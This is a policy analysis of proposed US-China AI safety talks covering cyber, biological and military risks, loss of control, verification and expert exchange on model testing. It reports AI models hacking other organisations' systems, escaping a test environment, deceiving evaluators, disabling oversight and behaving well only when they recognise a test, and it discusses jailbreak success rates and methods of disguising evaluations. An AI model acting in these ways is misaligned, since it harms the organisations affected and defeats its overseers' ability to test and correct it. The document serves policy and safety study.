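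The two governments might limit their own conduct by promising not to use AI to attack hospitals, power stations or banks. But their record on such promises is poor. In 2015 they promised not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes that promise as short-lived and unenforceable. Asia Society considers cyber operations especially sensitive because of the American allegations about infrastructure and stolen technology. The two governments will therefore find it hard to restrain their own cyber operations, even though the danger of cyberattacks did most to revive the talks.

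### Biological and chemical weapons

The fear is that a model could give a small group knowledge it lacks, such as how to make a pathogen or a nerve agent. The heads of major AI companies warned in a public letter that AI could lower the knowledge barriers to biological weapons, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. McGuire, who is sceptical of Chinese intentions on almost everything else, accepts that a non-state group with such a weapon could be catastrophic for both countries and that they will eventually have to cooperate to deal with the danger.

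Asia Society suggests that misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to have these capabilities. Both countries also have relevant work that experts could discuss. The US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have been testing Anthropic's models for help with nuclear and radiological weapons since April 2024, in a top-secret setting. With Anthropic, they have developed classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers. The second version of China's official AI Safety Governance Framework (2025) lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among its risks and includes a system for grading risks.

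An agreement might therefore commit each government to have its leading models tested for such help before release, and to tell the other that it has done so. Neither government would have to reveal the test questions. Singer warns against sharing specialist biological knowledge that could itself increase the danger, or testers' methods for drawing sensitive information out of a model. He adds that some of the best precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, would have to be worldwide.

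The two governments share an interest in stopping terrorists and criminals, but less clearly in restraining their own weapons programmes. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. A promise by both governments to keep AI out of their own weapons laboratories would be much harder to trust than a promise to test commercial models.

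### Loss of control

The Center for American Progress, the strongest advocate of putting loss of control first, bases much of its case on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic last July that models in internal use had hacked into other organizations' systems. Both companies paused training of their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The Center fears worse incidents as models do more of the work of building their successors, because development could then move faster than people's ability to understand or correct the results. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the American government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning slow the automation of AI development when safety requires it.

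Neither state wants to slow down alone. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center sees some hope in this because he might change his position if China were willing to pause, but it admits that he might not.

The Center's argument relies on China's self-interest rather than its goodwill. A rogue system that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the Center thinks the Party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a model under investor pressure than about China's own companies. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, though it is consistent with Xi's repeated demand that AI stay under human control.

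The Center proposed five results for the September round:

- an emergency line for AI safety concerns;
- a definition of the kind of "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish their research on alignment (making models do what their developers intend) and control;
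- a statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI.

The governments announced a channel and a date for more talks, but neither a definition of such a threat nor a plan to discuss the speed of development. Sharing alignment research may be the easiest of the remaining proposals. The Center argues that Americans could benefit from publishing even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build the methods into open-weight models that people use everywhere. Pacing may be the hardest, because a country that slowed down while its rival secretly continued could lose its lead.

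Addressing loss of control also has some support on the American right. Before the May summit, a commentary in the conservative outlet Townhall (2026) argued for competing with China while putting guardrails on weaponization and "runaway AI". It cited tests in which American companies' models tried to deceive evaluators or disable oversight.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler ask what would happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another's. The affected commander would have to decide quickly whether someone had ordered the attack or collision. Both countries' forces operate in East Asia and in cyberspace, so neither can remove this danger by improving only its own rules.

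Stokes and Remler want the two sides to exchange views on such cases and, over time, agree on norms. The United States could start from its own principles for military AI, which 54 other countries support through an international framework launched in 2023. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) makes a more demanding proposal. Under American law, a president must already sign a formal "finding" before a covert operation, and the article proposes requiring a similar one for any AI system integrated into lethal targeting. It argues that Washington could then demand the same transparency from China's Central Military Commission. It also calls for a cabinet-level meeting on military red lines before the end of 2026.

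An AI system used in nuclear command might mistake something harmless for an attack, or give leaders bad advice when they have only minutes to decide. The 2024 agreement on human control leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and options that reach the person deciding. Stokes and Remler want working-level experts to define human control in concrete terms. Sun similarly proposes detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling the risk, and would also bring in Russia, Britain and France.

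Stokes and Remler call military AI the "most tractable issue". Both countries want to avoid an accidental war, they argue, whereas their companies compete for customers and their political systems differ over social questions. They may be right about the shared interest, but the officials who lead the dialogue have no authority over the armed forces. According to Asia Society, neither China's Commerce Ministry nor its Foreign Ministry can make the military and security agencies comply. Stokes and Remler suggest that the presidents leave the details to the newly revived talks between the two militaries. That would fit the separate memorandum on military crisis communication that the governments are planning, and it would give the AI dialogue more time for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

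### How far an agreement should go

People who agree on which subjects the dialogue should cover still differ a good deal about what the governments should promise. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. CICIR warned in its May essay that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social emergencies, and cited Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. As AI Safety in China describes them, both call for joint work without specifying limits on either country.

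Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in remarks quoted by Brookings that the two governments could set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines in five areas: AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Four of these could hurt both countries, but model theft is mainly an American complaint about Chinese companies, and including it would give Chinese negotiators a reason to bring up chips. Triolo did not expect quick results. In July, Quartz (2026) quoted his prediction that the first meeting would try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model.

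MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, think the next phase of talks cannot deliver even Triolo's mechanism. McGuire treats limits on development as a distant goal in his own article, although they present him as more ambitious than Triolo. He led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He believes that China would neither accept a meaningful limit now nor keep to one. For now, he wants a dialogue confined to safety, alongside a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls.

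McGuire argues that China will not restrain itself while it thinks it can catch up. In May he estimated the American lead at eight months and thought that closing the loopholes in the controls could extend it to 18 or 24. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a serious threat and might accept limits on their own development in return for modest limits on America's. In his view, they would also be more likely to comply because they would fear that the US could use its superior models to detect cheating.

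This plan depends on the American lead widening, but it has been shrinking. In October, China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark percentages do not convert neatly into months of lead, and McGuire could reply that Washington never closed the loopholes. But even if the policy worked, a government with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept limits on itself. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued that the chip controls have failed and that the two countries should negotiate a safety agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China.

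### Verification and the arms-control objection

R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, supports talks but opposes any formal limit, citing two earlier agreements. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships, but Japan left the system in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Biological Weapons Convention failed because the Soviet Union stayed in and cheated. R Street argues that limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on ships, because a model's parameter count doesn't show how capable it is, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. McGuire agrees that any limit on China's development would now be impossible to verify.

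Better verification would not have saved the naval treaty, because governments could measure battleships and Japan left openly. The treaty shows the risk of relying on a partner who may leave, which an exit clause or a short-term agreement would reduce. The Soviet case is a stronger warning, and it applies directly to pacing and to promises about secret military programmes.

Much of the security-risk agenda does not depend on verification, though. If China promised to test its models for help with biological weapons but failed to do so, the United States would be no worse off for having tested its own. The same is true of publishing alignment research or discussing drone collisions. Verification matters when keeping a promise puts a country at a disadvantage if the other breaks it, and negotiators could postpone such promises until they can check them. In MacCarthy and Schonander's Cold War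 example, the two rivals worked together on inspection methods before they trusted each other.

Mutual suspicion is a broader problem. McGuire says the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned before the September round that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

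The state broadcaster also published two conditions for the talks, which the Center for American Progress takes seriously. The first is that the delegations separate real security threats from technological competition, and the second is that the United States show that any rules bind its own companies. The Center thinks Washington has partly met the second, since it had restricted Anthropic's models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release, but had placed no such restrictions on Chinese models. A Chinese official might answer that the June order targeted foreigners, including Chinese users. The first condition is more promising, because an agreed list of real threats would also make it harder for either side to present a trade complaint as a safety concern.

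Lewis objects to the whole approach because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data for arms control. He would have them discuss standards, principles and guidelines instead. Asia Society also doubts that arms control suits talks about testing and releasing models, because so much private money is at stake. These are good reasons not to open with a treaty that limits development. They are weaker objections to Triolo's crisis mechanism or Stokes and Remler's talks on military accidents, which could begin with rough information and improve as the two sides learned more.

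Talks could also narrow the differences Lewis describes. McGuire notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them in 1962, and that nine months later they had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. He doubts Chinese leaders, who never went through such a crisis, feel the same urgency. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, believes the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed. She calls the attack on Hugging Face the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. Building on her point, the Center for American Progress recommended that the American delegation open the talks with a technical briefing on the incident and take questions from the Chinese side.

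## The case for technical exchange between experts

Supporters of technical exchange want to fill most of the seats with technical experts. A briefing on the Hugging Face attack, for example, would be of little use unless someone on the Chinese side could ask how the model got out of its test environment and someone on the American side could answer. Supporters also point out that neither country is good at testing AI models yet. Singer describes the tests in both countries as young, mostly unstandardized and technically complex. Developers also keep updating models after release, and users discover new abilities in them. A better way to test whether a model can help someone build a pathogen would be useful to both countries, whatever their governments think of each other.

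Sharing such a method needs no concession. A government that lowers a tariff gives something up, but an American tester who explains how to check a result can go on using the method at home. The United States would even gain if Chinese laboratories adopted it, since a dangerous Chinese model could do harm in America. (All this assumes that the method does not also help the other side build stronger models, which is not always easy to ensure.)

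Regular meetings may also make later agreements possible. During the Cold War, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from this case that a record of contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. This is only one case, and the device's purpose was easy to explain, whereas AI specialists would first have to agree on terms. But if they had already spent a year debating what counts as a successful attack on a model's safeguards, they should need less time to define a dangerous model when their ministers ask.

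Specialists in the two countries may already have more in common than their governments do. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive people strategically, according to Christina Knight and Scott Singer's 2026 Foreign Affairs article, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to his own company's.

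### Designs for a standing exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander have the most detailed plan for the meetings. In their July article for Brookings, they ask for permanent ties between technical specialists in the relevant agencies of both governments, who would meet often and on a fixed schedule. The specialists would discuss only hacking, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. At each meeting, they would explain how they assess these risks before a model's release and what they do to reduce them, including alignment work and ways to confine a model to a safe environment. Either side might also promise to contact the other between meetings about anything urgent. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the meetings to aim for a treaty or even shared norms.

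They think the arrangement could later include other countries, as a version of what the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, calls a trans-governmental network. In these networks, specialized regulators deal directly with each other. One for AI, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has existed since November 2024, but China was not a founding member.

Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren draw on this precedent in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both gain something practical or strategic. For AI, they propose starting with shared definitions and a routine exchange of information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.

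MacCarthy and Schonander rely on the idea of parallel action, which Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). If American testers described a way to detect that a model was evading its operators, a Chinese laboratory might adopt it because it feared the same behavior, without having to offer the Americans anything in return.

Sheehan expects the most important decisions to come from within each country. Talks can still improve safety practices on both sides and let each government know what the other is doing. When officials know nothing about their rival's tests, they tend to assume the rival has abandoned safety to win, and have more reason to hurry too.

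Sheehan wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the risks without having to believe its promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can ask how they test for it, and the answers will often show how much work they have done. This seems right up to a point, because a delegation that has never run a test would struggle with the second or third question. But it would be much harder to catch a government that understands a danger and decides to ignore it. Sheehan concedes that good answers guarantee nothing, and would weigh them together with an analysis of the other side's interests.

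If Chinese officials offered to improve AI safety in exchange for American chips, he would refuse, because he thinks a government that improved safety only as a concession would do it half-heartedly.

Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how China regulates AI in practice, even though Americans have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer. Over four years, Chinese regulators have built a system of compulsory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and the government. It now includes rules for labelling AI-made content and for companion chatbots. Much of the system began as a way to control information, and Sheehan does not want Americans to copy it. He also expects some future advances in testing to come from Chinese researchers, who have been inventive with far less computing power.

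Kyle Chan's "selective sharing" would require the least from the two governments at the start. At the October event that China Daily reported, he suggested beginning with limited information about incidents of concern, including already public material, and adding to it over time. The delegations would not first have to negotiate what each must disclose, and could start with the Hugging Face attack, which both sides can read about, and discuss which precautions would have stopped the model. In an earlier interview with Brookings, Chan argued that even narrow sharing would help agencies and companies recognize recurring tactics, improve their detection systems and prepare countermeasures. Public information is limited, though, because companies and governments choose what to publish.

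Knight and Singer want the two sides to agree on a few severe dangers that clearly threaten both, and then compare ways of reducing them. They would draw on existing work such as the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science, and on joint tests by Britain and the United States. In the second step, experts would discuss how to look for a danger but withhold the details of what they find. Knight and Singer add that China, which has less capacity to measure catastrophic risks, would need to invest in that capacity to make the exchange worthwhile.

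### What a session would contain

Experts from the two countries could discuss how to test whether AI models make it easier to produce a biological weapon. A written quiz would show whether a model gives correct answers, but not whether an amateur could use them in a laboratory. Knight and Singer describe a "wet-lab proxy study" that would test this more directly. Researchers with different levels of training work in a secure laboratory on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, some with a model's help and some with only the published literature. The organizers measure whether the model makes them faster or more accurate. The two delegations could compare how many people they recruit, how they choose the harmless task and what security the laboratory needs, without revealing the techniques their experts use to get information from a model.

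The experts could then discuss red-teaming. Human red teams are slow, so both countries need to know when they can use another language model instead. They also need ways to test models inside other software, because a model that is safe when it only answers questions may be unsafe once it has a web browser and permission to run code.

A standard for reporting results would make such comparisons easier. A report might state which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had, how many attempts it got and how well people did on the same task. Without these details, the delegations would struggle to compare their figures. According to American government research that Knight and Singer cite, standard methods of getting around safeguards drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American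 models. Chinese experts would probably want to know which methods and requests the Americans used, so that they could try to repeat the test. They would have a strong reason to repair the model if they got the same result, while a different result would teach the Americans something about their test. Either outcome would be consistent with Cai's condition that China not simply accept one country's results.

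Testers judging a safeguard need to measure at least how many harmful requests get through and how many legitimate ones it blocks. A filter that refuses every question about viruses would stop terrorists, but it would also stop people developing vaccines. Knight and Singer think current safeguards do badly on both counts. They would let the experts discuss content filters, limits on what a model can do and restrictions on who can use it, because these tools are outside the model. They would exclude methods that require access to the model's inner workings.

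### Models that recognize a test

At the October event, Sheehan named the harder problem of testing systems that may behave differently once they recognize an evaluation. In an alignment evaluation, testers put a model in a situation where it could do something its developers do not want, such as disabling a monitoring program, and watch what it does. The result is useful only if the model would do the same in ordinary work, but a model that suspects a test might behave well only during the test.

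Suppose testers run 500 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. If every run counts as evidence about ordinary use, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below 0.6 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 450 of the runs, only the other 50 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. From those 50, testers can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 6 percent. The true rate could be higher still, since the scenarios that aroused no suspicion may also have been the least likely to prompt bad behaviour.

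This is the pessimistic reading. A model can suspect that it is being tested without necessarily changing its behaviour. It might also be just as suspicious in real use, and so behave equally well there. Testers cannot easily tell these possibilities apart. They can read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, but that may not include every suspicion.

The problem is the same in both countries because it arises from a model's ability to notice that a situation looks artificial. Chinese regulators who relied on a test before registering a model could pass one that had merely recognized the test, and so could an American company. When the two governments act in parallel, each one's mistakes matter to the other. If China told the United States in good faith that a model had passed, but the test had shown only that the model behaved well when observed, American officials would be relying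 on a false result.

Experts from the two countries could compare several partial remedies. They could build scenarios from records of real work so that fewer details reveal the test, or sort the runs by whether the model voiced suspicion and report the two groups separately. They could also monitor the model after release. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents, so if audits become less reliable, oversight has to rely more on the other two. Sheehan also raised the question of how to build sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run tests, that will contain the models. This is more urgent when tests are more realistic, because a realistic test gives the model working tools.

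Private meetings are safer than published papers for sharing how testers disguise a test. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so a detailed public account of these methods could help later models recognize a test.

### The testers on each side

The people who could hold this conversation are scattered across institutions, and few of them have much power over what companies release. Asia Society mapped these institutions in June.

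| Body | What it could contribute | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Tests of advanced models from five leading companies | Can recommend, but cannot block a release |
| National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories | Secret tests for nuclear and radiological misuse | No general say over releases |
| National Security Agency | Knowledge of hacking and secret tests of it | Strong influence in Washington, but as a spy agency an awkward early participant |
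| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Contacts among leading Chinese institutes | No power to negotiate, and does not test models itself |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its own tests and a framework for managing extreme risks | A research institute, not a regulator |
| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | The risk grades in China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Writes standards |
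| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessments and registration | Clears AI services for public use |

The American testing centre is the obvious choice to lead for the United States, but its leadership has been unstable this year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI all let it test their models, under agreements they could end. In April, the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By then, the House Science Committee had advanced a bill that would give the centre a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

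In early November, the centre still had no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics could now influence the centre's findings, while others hope that it will gain influence and money. In a dialogue, Chinese experts might have more reason to doubt the centre's results, but its staff might also be closer to someone who could act on them.

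Secrecy may limit what the Americans can say. An executive order that Trump signed in June sets up a process in which security agencies, working with the centre, measure how well new models can hack. Developers can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The benchmark used to decide which models need this testing is secret, so the Americans may be unable to discuss it.

China has no equivalent of the centre. CnAISDA, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, and as of June only some of them tested models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an institute at Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy's participation would be awkward because the United States put it on its trade blacklist in 2025. Asia Society suggests that the presence of Zeng Yi would be a sign of how seriously China takes the technical side.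 Zeng runs a separate AI safety institute in Beijing and has served on a United Nations advisory body. Asia Society also thinks the dialogue could push China to concentrate its testing in fewer, stronger institutions, which would give the Americans a clearer counterpart.

The companies know their own models best. Singer advises the US government to prepare with them so that nobody accidentally reveals trade secrets, but to remember that they have their own interests. Knight and Singer also want Britain to help. The UK AI Security Institute could talk to each side separately when US-China relations are bad, and its larger budget may give it more to offer than CAISI.

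### Whether anyone would act on the results

Most of the people who know how to test a model cannot decide what happens to it. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. A joint team might conclude that a new model gives amateurs real help with pathogens, and the developer could still release it. In the US, CAISI could only advise against the release. China's cyberspace regulator could refuse to register the model for public use, but nobody on the joint team could order it to. The regulator's checks have also long focused on politically sensitive content.

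Unofficial talks have the same weakness, because the governments are free to ignore the answers they produce. They are still useful. Brookings and Tsinghua have kept up a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security through several bad periods in US-China relations, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits it with exploring questions before the governments had fully worked out their positions.

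Knight and Singer describe a case that ended better. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and the Chinese government, which had at first praised it, punished him. China then outlawed unauthorized editing of genes that pass to children and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer take this as evidence that the two countries can come to share a view of a risk. The scientists identified the danger, but they needed the state to change the law, and it did so only after a public scandal.

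Chan replies that official approval from Beijing makes the experts' work possible. This is plausible, given how little contact there has been. Asia Society wrote in June that American officials, including those at the testing centre, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international conferences both attended. Approval may soon matter more for the Chinese. Two ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to prevent AI from escaping control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say normal international exchanges can continue, but a Chinese researcher unsure whether a testing method counts as a controlled technology would want an official to confirm that it doesn't before describing it to Americans.

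Approving a technical exchange does not ensure that anyone will act on its findings, however. Before the September round, there were rumours that China would send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who has influence over the body that supervises the cyberspace regulator. The job went instead to He Lifeng, who handles finance and trade. He can approve a meeting of testers, but he would have to persuade other parts of the government to use what the testers learned.

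Parallel action answers the objection better, because experts could use much of what they learn from each other without a minister's approval. If someone from the Shanghai AI Laboratory heard about a better way to disguise a test, the laboratory could try it the following week. Experts need political authority when they want a rule, such as a level of danger above which no company may release a model. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one or two years, with expert bodies comparing tests and political and security officials overseeing them. The simplest way to connect the layers would be for the experts to send each report to Bessent and He, who would have to accept or reject its recommendations at the next round.

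American experts also need political cover. After Burns lost his post over a former employer, a government scientist might reasonably hesitate to spend two days with Chinese counterparts unless the invitation came from Bessent or the president.

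## Whether the two governments fear the same risks

If officials in Washington and Beijing both already worry most about hacking, engineered pathogens and AI models that escape human control, their shared concerns are nearly the same as the gravest dangers, and it matters little which the dialogue starts from. If their worries differ, a dialogue limited to shared concerns will leave out much of what advocates of a security agenda want to discuss.

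Well-informed people disagree about whether the two governments fear the same risks. In a report launched in July, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, argued that policymakers in very different political systems keep identifying the same four extreme risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, puts cyber escalation first among them and AI help with biological or chemical weapons second. But Lewis, the former negotiator, thinks the two sides perceive the risks differently. Both views could be right, since officials can name the same danger and still disagree about who would cause it, who would suffer and how to test for it.

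### What a line-by-line comparison found

The most systematic evidence comes from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out think-tank reports and international declarations because they wanted to know what each country's institutions tell audiences at home.

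The researchers read every document line by line, extracted 430 passages and tagged each by the risk or remedy it discussed. Two of them then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved differences in their grades by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed. "Moderate" meant that the two sides shared some understanding but differed in important ways, and "weak" meant that they mostly differed.

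Of eight kinds of risk, only two were graded "strong", AI systems telling users too little about how they work and AI systems being unreliable. The five graded "moderate" were fragility under unusual conditions, bias, the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions, weak cybersecurity, and dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. Privacy was graded "weak". Military use and unemployment were not among the eight. A dialogue that had applied the shared-concerns rule strictly in 2024 would therefore have started with user information and reliability, and reached biological weapons later, if at all.

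Siddiqui and colleagues did find "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are one part of the dangerous-capabilities category. Even there, the two sides meant somewhat different things. The CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank that tests models, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was how much a model adds to what a person could already find on the internet.

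Each view leads to a different test. A model might fail a test for forbidden content by reciting a textbook passage on chlorine gas, even though the passage gives a would-be poisoner nothing new. The same test might pass a model that gives real help by correcting an amateur's laboratory technique in neutral language. Two delegations could therefore both report that their models had passed a "chemical weapons test" when they had measured different things.

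The differences were larger for other capabilities. Both countries' documents mentioned AI-assisted hacking, but American officials also worried about accidentally improving an adversary's hacking skills. American companies listed mass persuasion as a danger. Chinese documents hardly mentioned it in those terms, although Chinese regulators have long supervised algorithms that can mobilize public opinion. Models that copy themselves or evade oversight caused some concern in China but were discussed much more in the United States.

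The two countries agreed less about remedies than about risks. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap only on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a range of experts and companies. They rated overlap as moderate on evaluations and adversarial testing, and as weak on risk assessments, disclosure and legal liability. The disagreement over open-weight models is similar, since both governments dislike the same outcome but reject each other's remedy.

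The sample limits what we can learn about governments from the study. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, and state and Party bodies only about a third. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. To some extent, then, the study compares Chinese companies with an American administration that has left office. The researchers also did not calculate how consistently they tagged the passages, so the line between "moderate" and "strong" depends a good deal on their judgement.

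Later work has mostly addressed other questions. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) repeats the finding that Chinese laboratories know about American tests for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted them. It also cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations have moved closer to American and British ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using 22 indicators and information up to 31 August. It warns against reading the results as a ranking. Readiness is also a poor guide to fear, because a government can be well prepared for a danger it considers remote or poorly prepared for one it greatly fears.

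### How the current documents compare

Both governments have issued important texts since Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis. In China, the standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, removed them from a later draft, and included them again in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The framework also covers AI's effects on jobs and still reflects the Communist Party's old preoccupation with "information content risks".

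American policy has swung more widely. Early in 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats China mainly as an opponent. Its headings, reproduced in Ernest Chiang's online notes, include countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and closing loopholes in export controls. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary for companies, identifies "constant vigilance" against foreign adversaries as a main theme.

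In June 2026, Trump signed two directives on AI. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets them as a turn towards caution. The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about hacking. Besides the secret tests of models' hacking ability, it set up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws and ordered help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

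On 29 September, four days after Xi's state visit ended, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on four layers of control: monitoring during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the companies should make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

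| Risk | China | United States | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for hacking and weapons | Framework 2.0: nuclear, biological and chemical misuse; abuse of open-source models. Earlier TC260 rules: AI-written malware | June order: hacking. September accord: hacking, biological and chemical threats | Close |
| Loss of control | Framework 2.0: a growing concern | Accord: alignment, and models that hack unprompted. June memorandum: "controllable" systems | Similar words, different emphasis |
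| Military use | Outside the civilian framework; 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons | June memorandum: faster adoption within the chain of command; same 2024 agreement | One narrow agreement |
| Social stability | Framework 2.0: "information content risks" | June memorandum: security agencies may not use AI to censor speech | Nearly opposite |
| Economic harm | Framework 2.0: effects on the labour market | Action Plan: retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI | Similar, but mainly domestic |

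The two governments' documents overlap most on misuse, and more than they did in 2024. Both governments now name biological and chemical weapons as risks, and both treat hacking as a present problem. A negotiator could open with a subject from the first row, which would satisfy both those who want the dialogue to focus on shared concerns and those who want it to focus on security risks.

Loss of control is harder to judge. The American wording followed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a similar one at Meta. In the June memorandum, however, "controllable" has two meanings. The President wanted operators to be able to monitor and correct their systems, and he also wanted to prevent any company from switching off or altering a system the armed forces rely on. The second aim is about suppliers, and Chinese officials would have no reason to discuss it with the United States. Chinese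 officials also use "controllable" broadly. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* quotes the official aim of a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for AI development, a phrase that could cover almost any kind of oversight.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a collection of statements from both countries, includes the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which both governments acknowledged "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges there. Three years after the Bletchley Declaration, the two governments still have not agreed on what to do about these issues.

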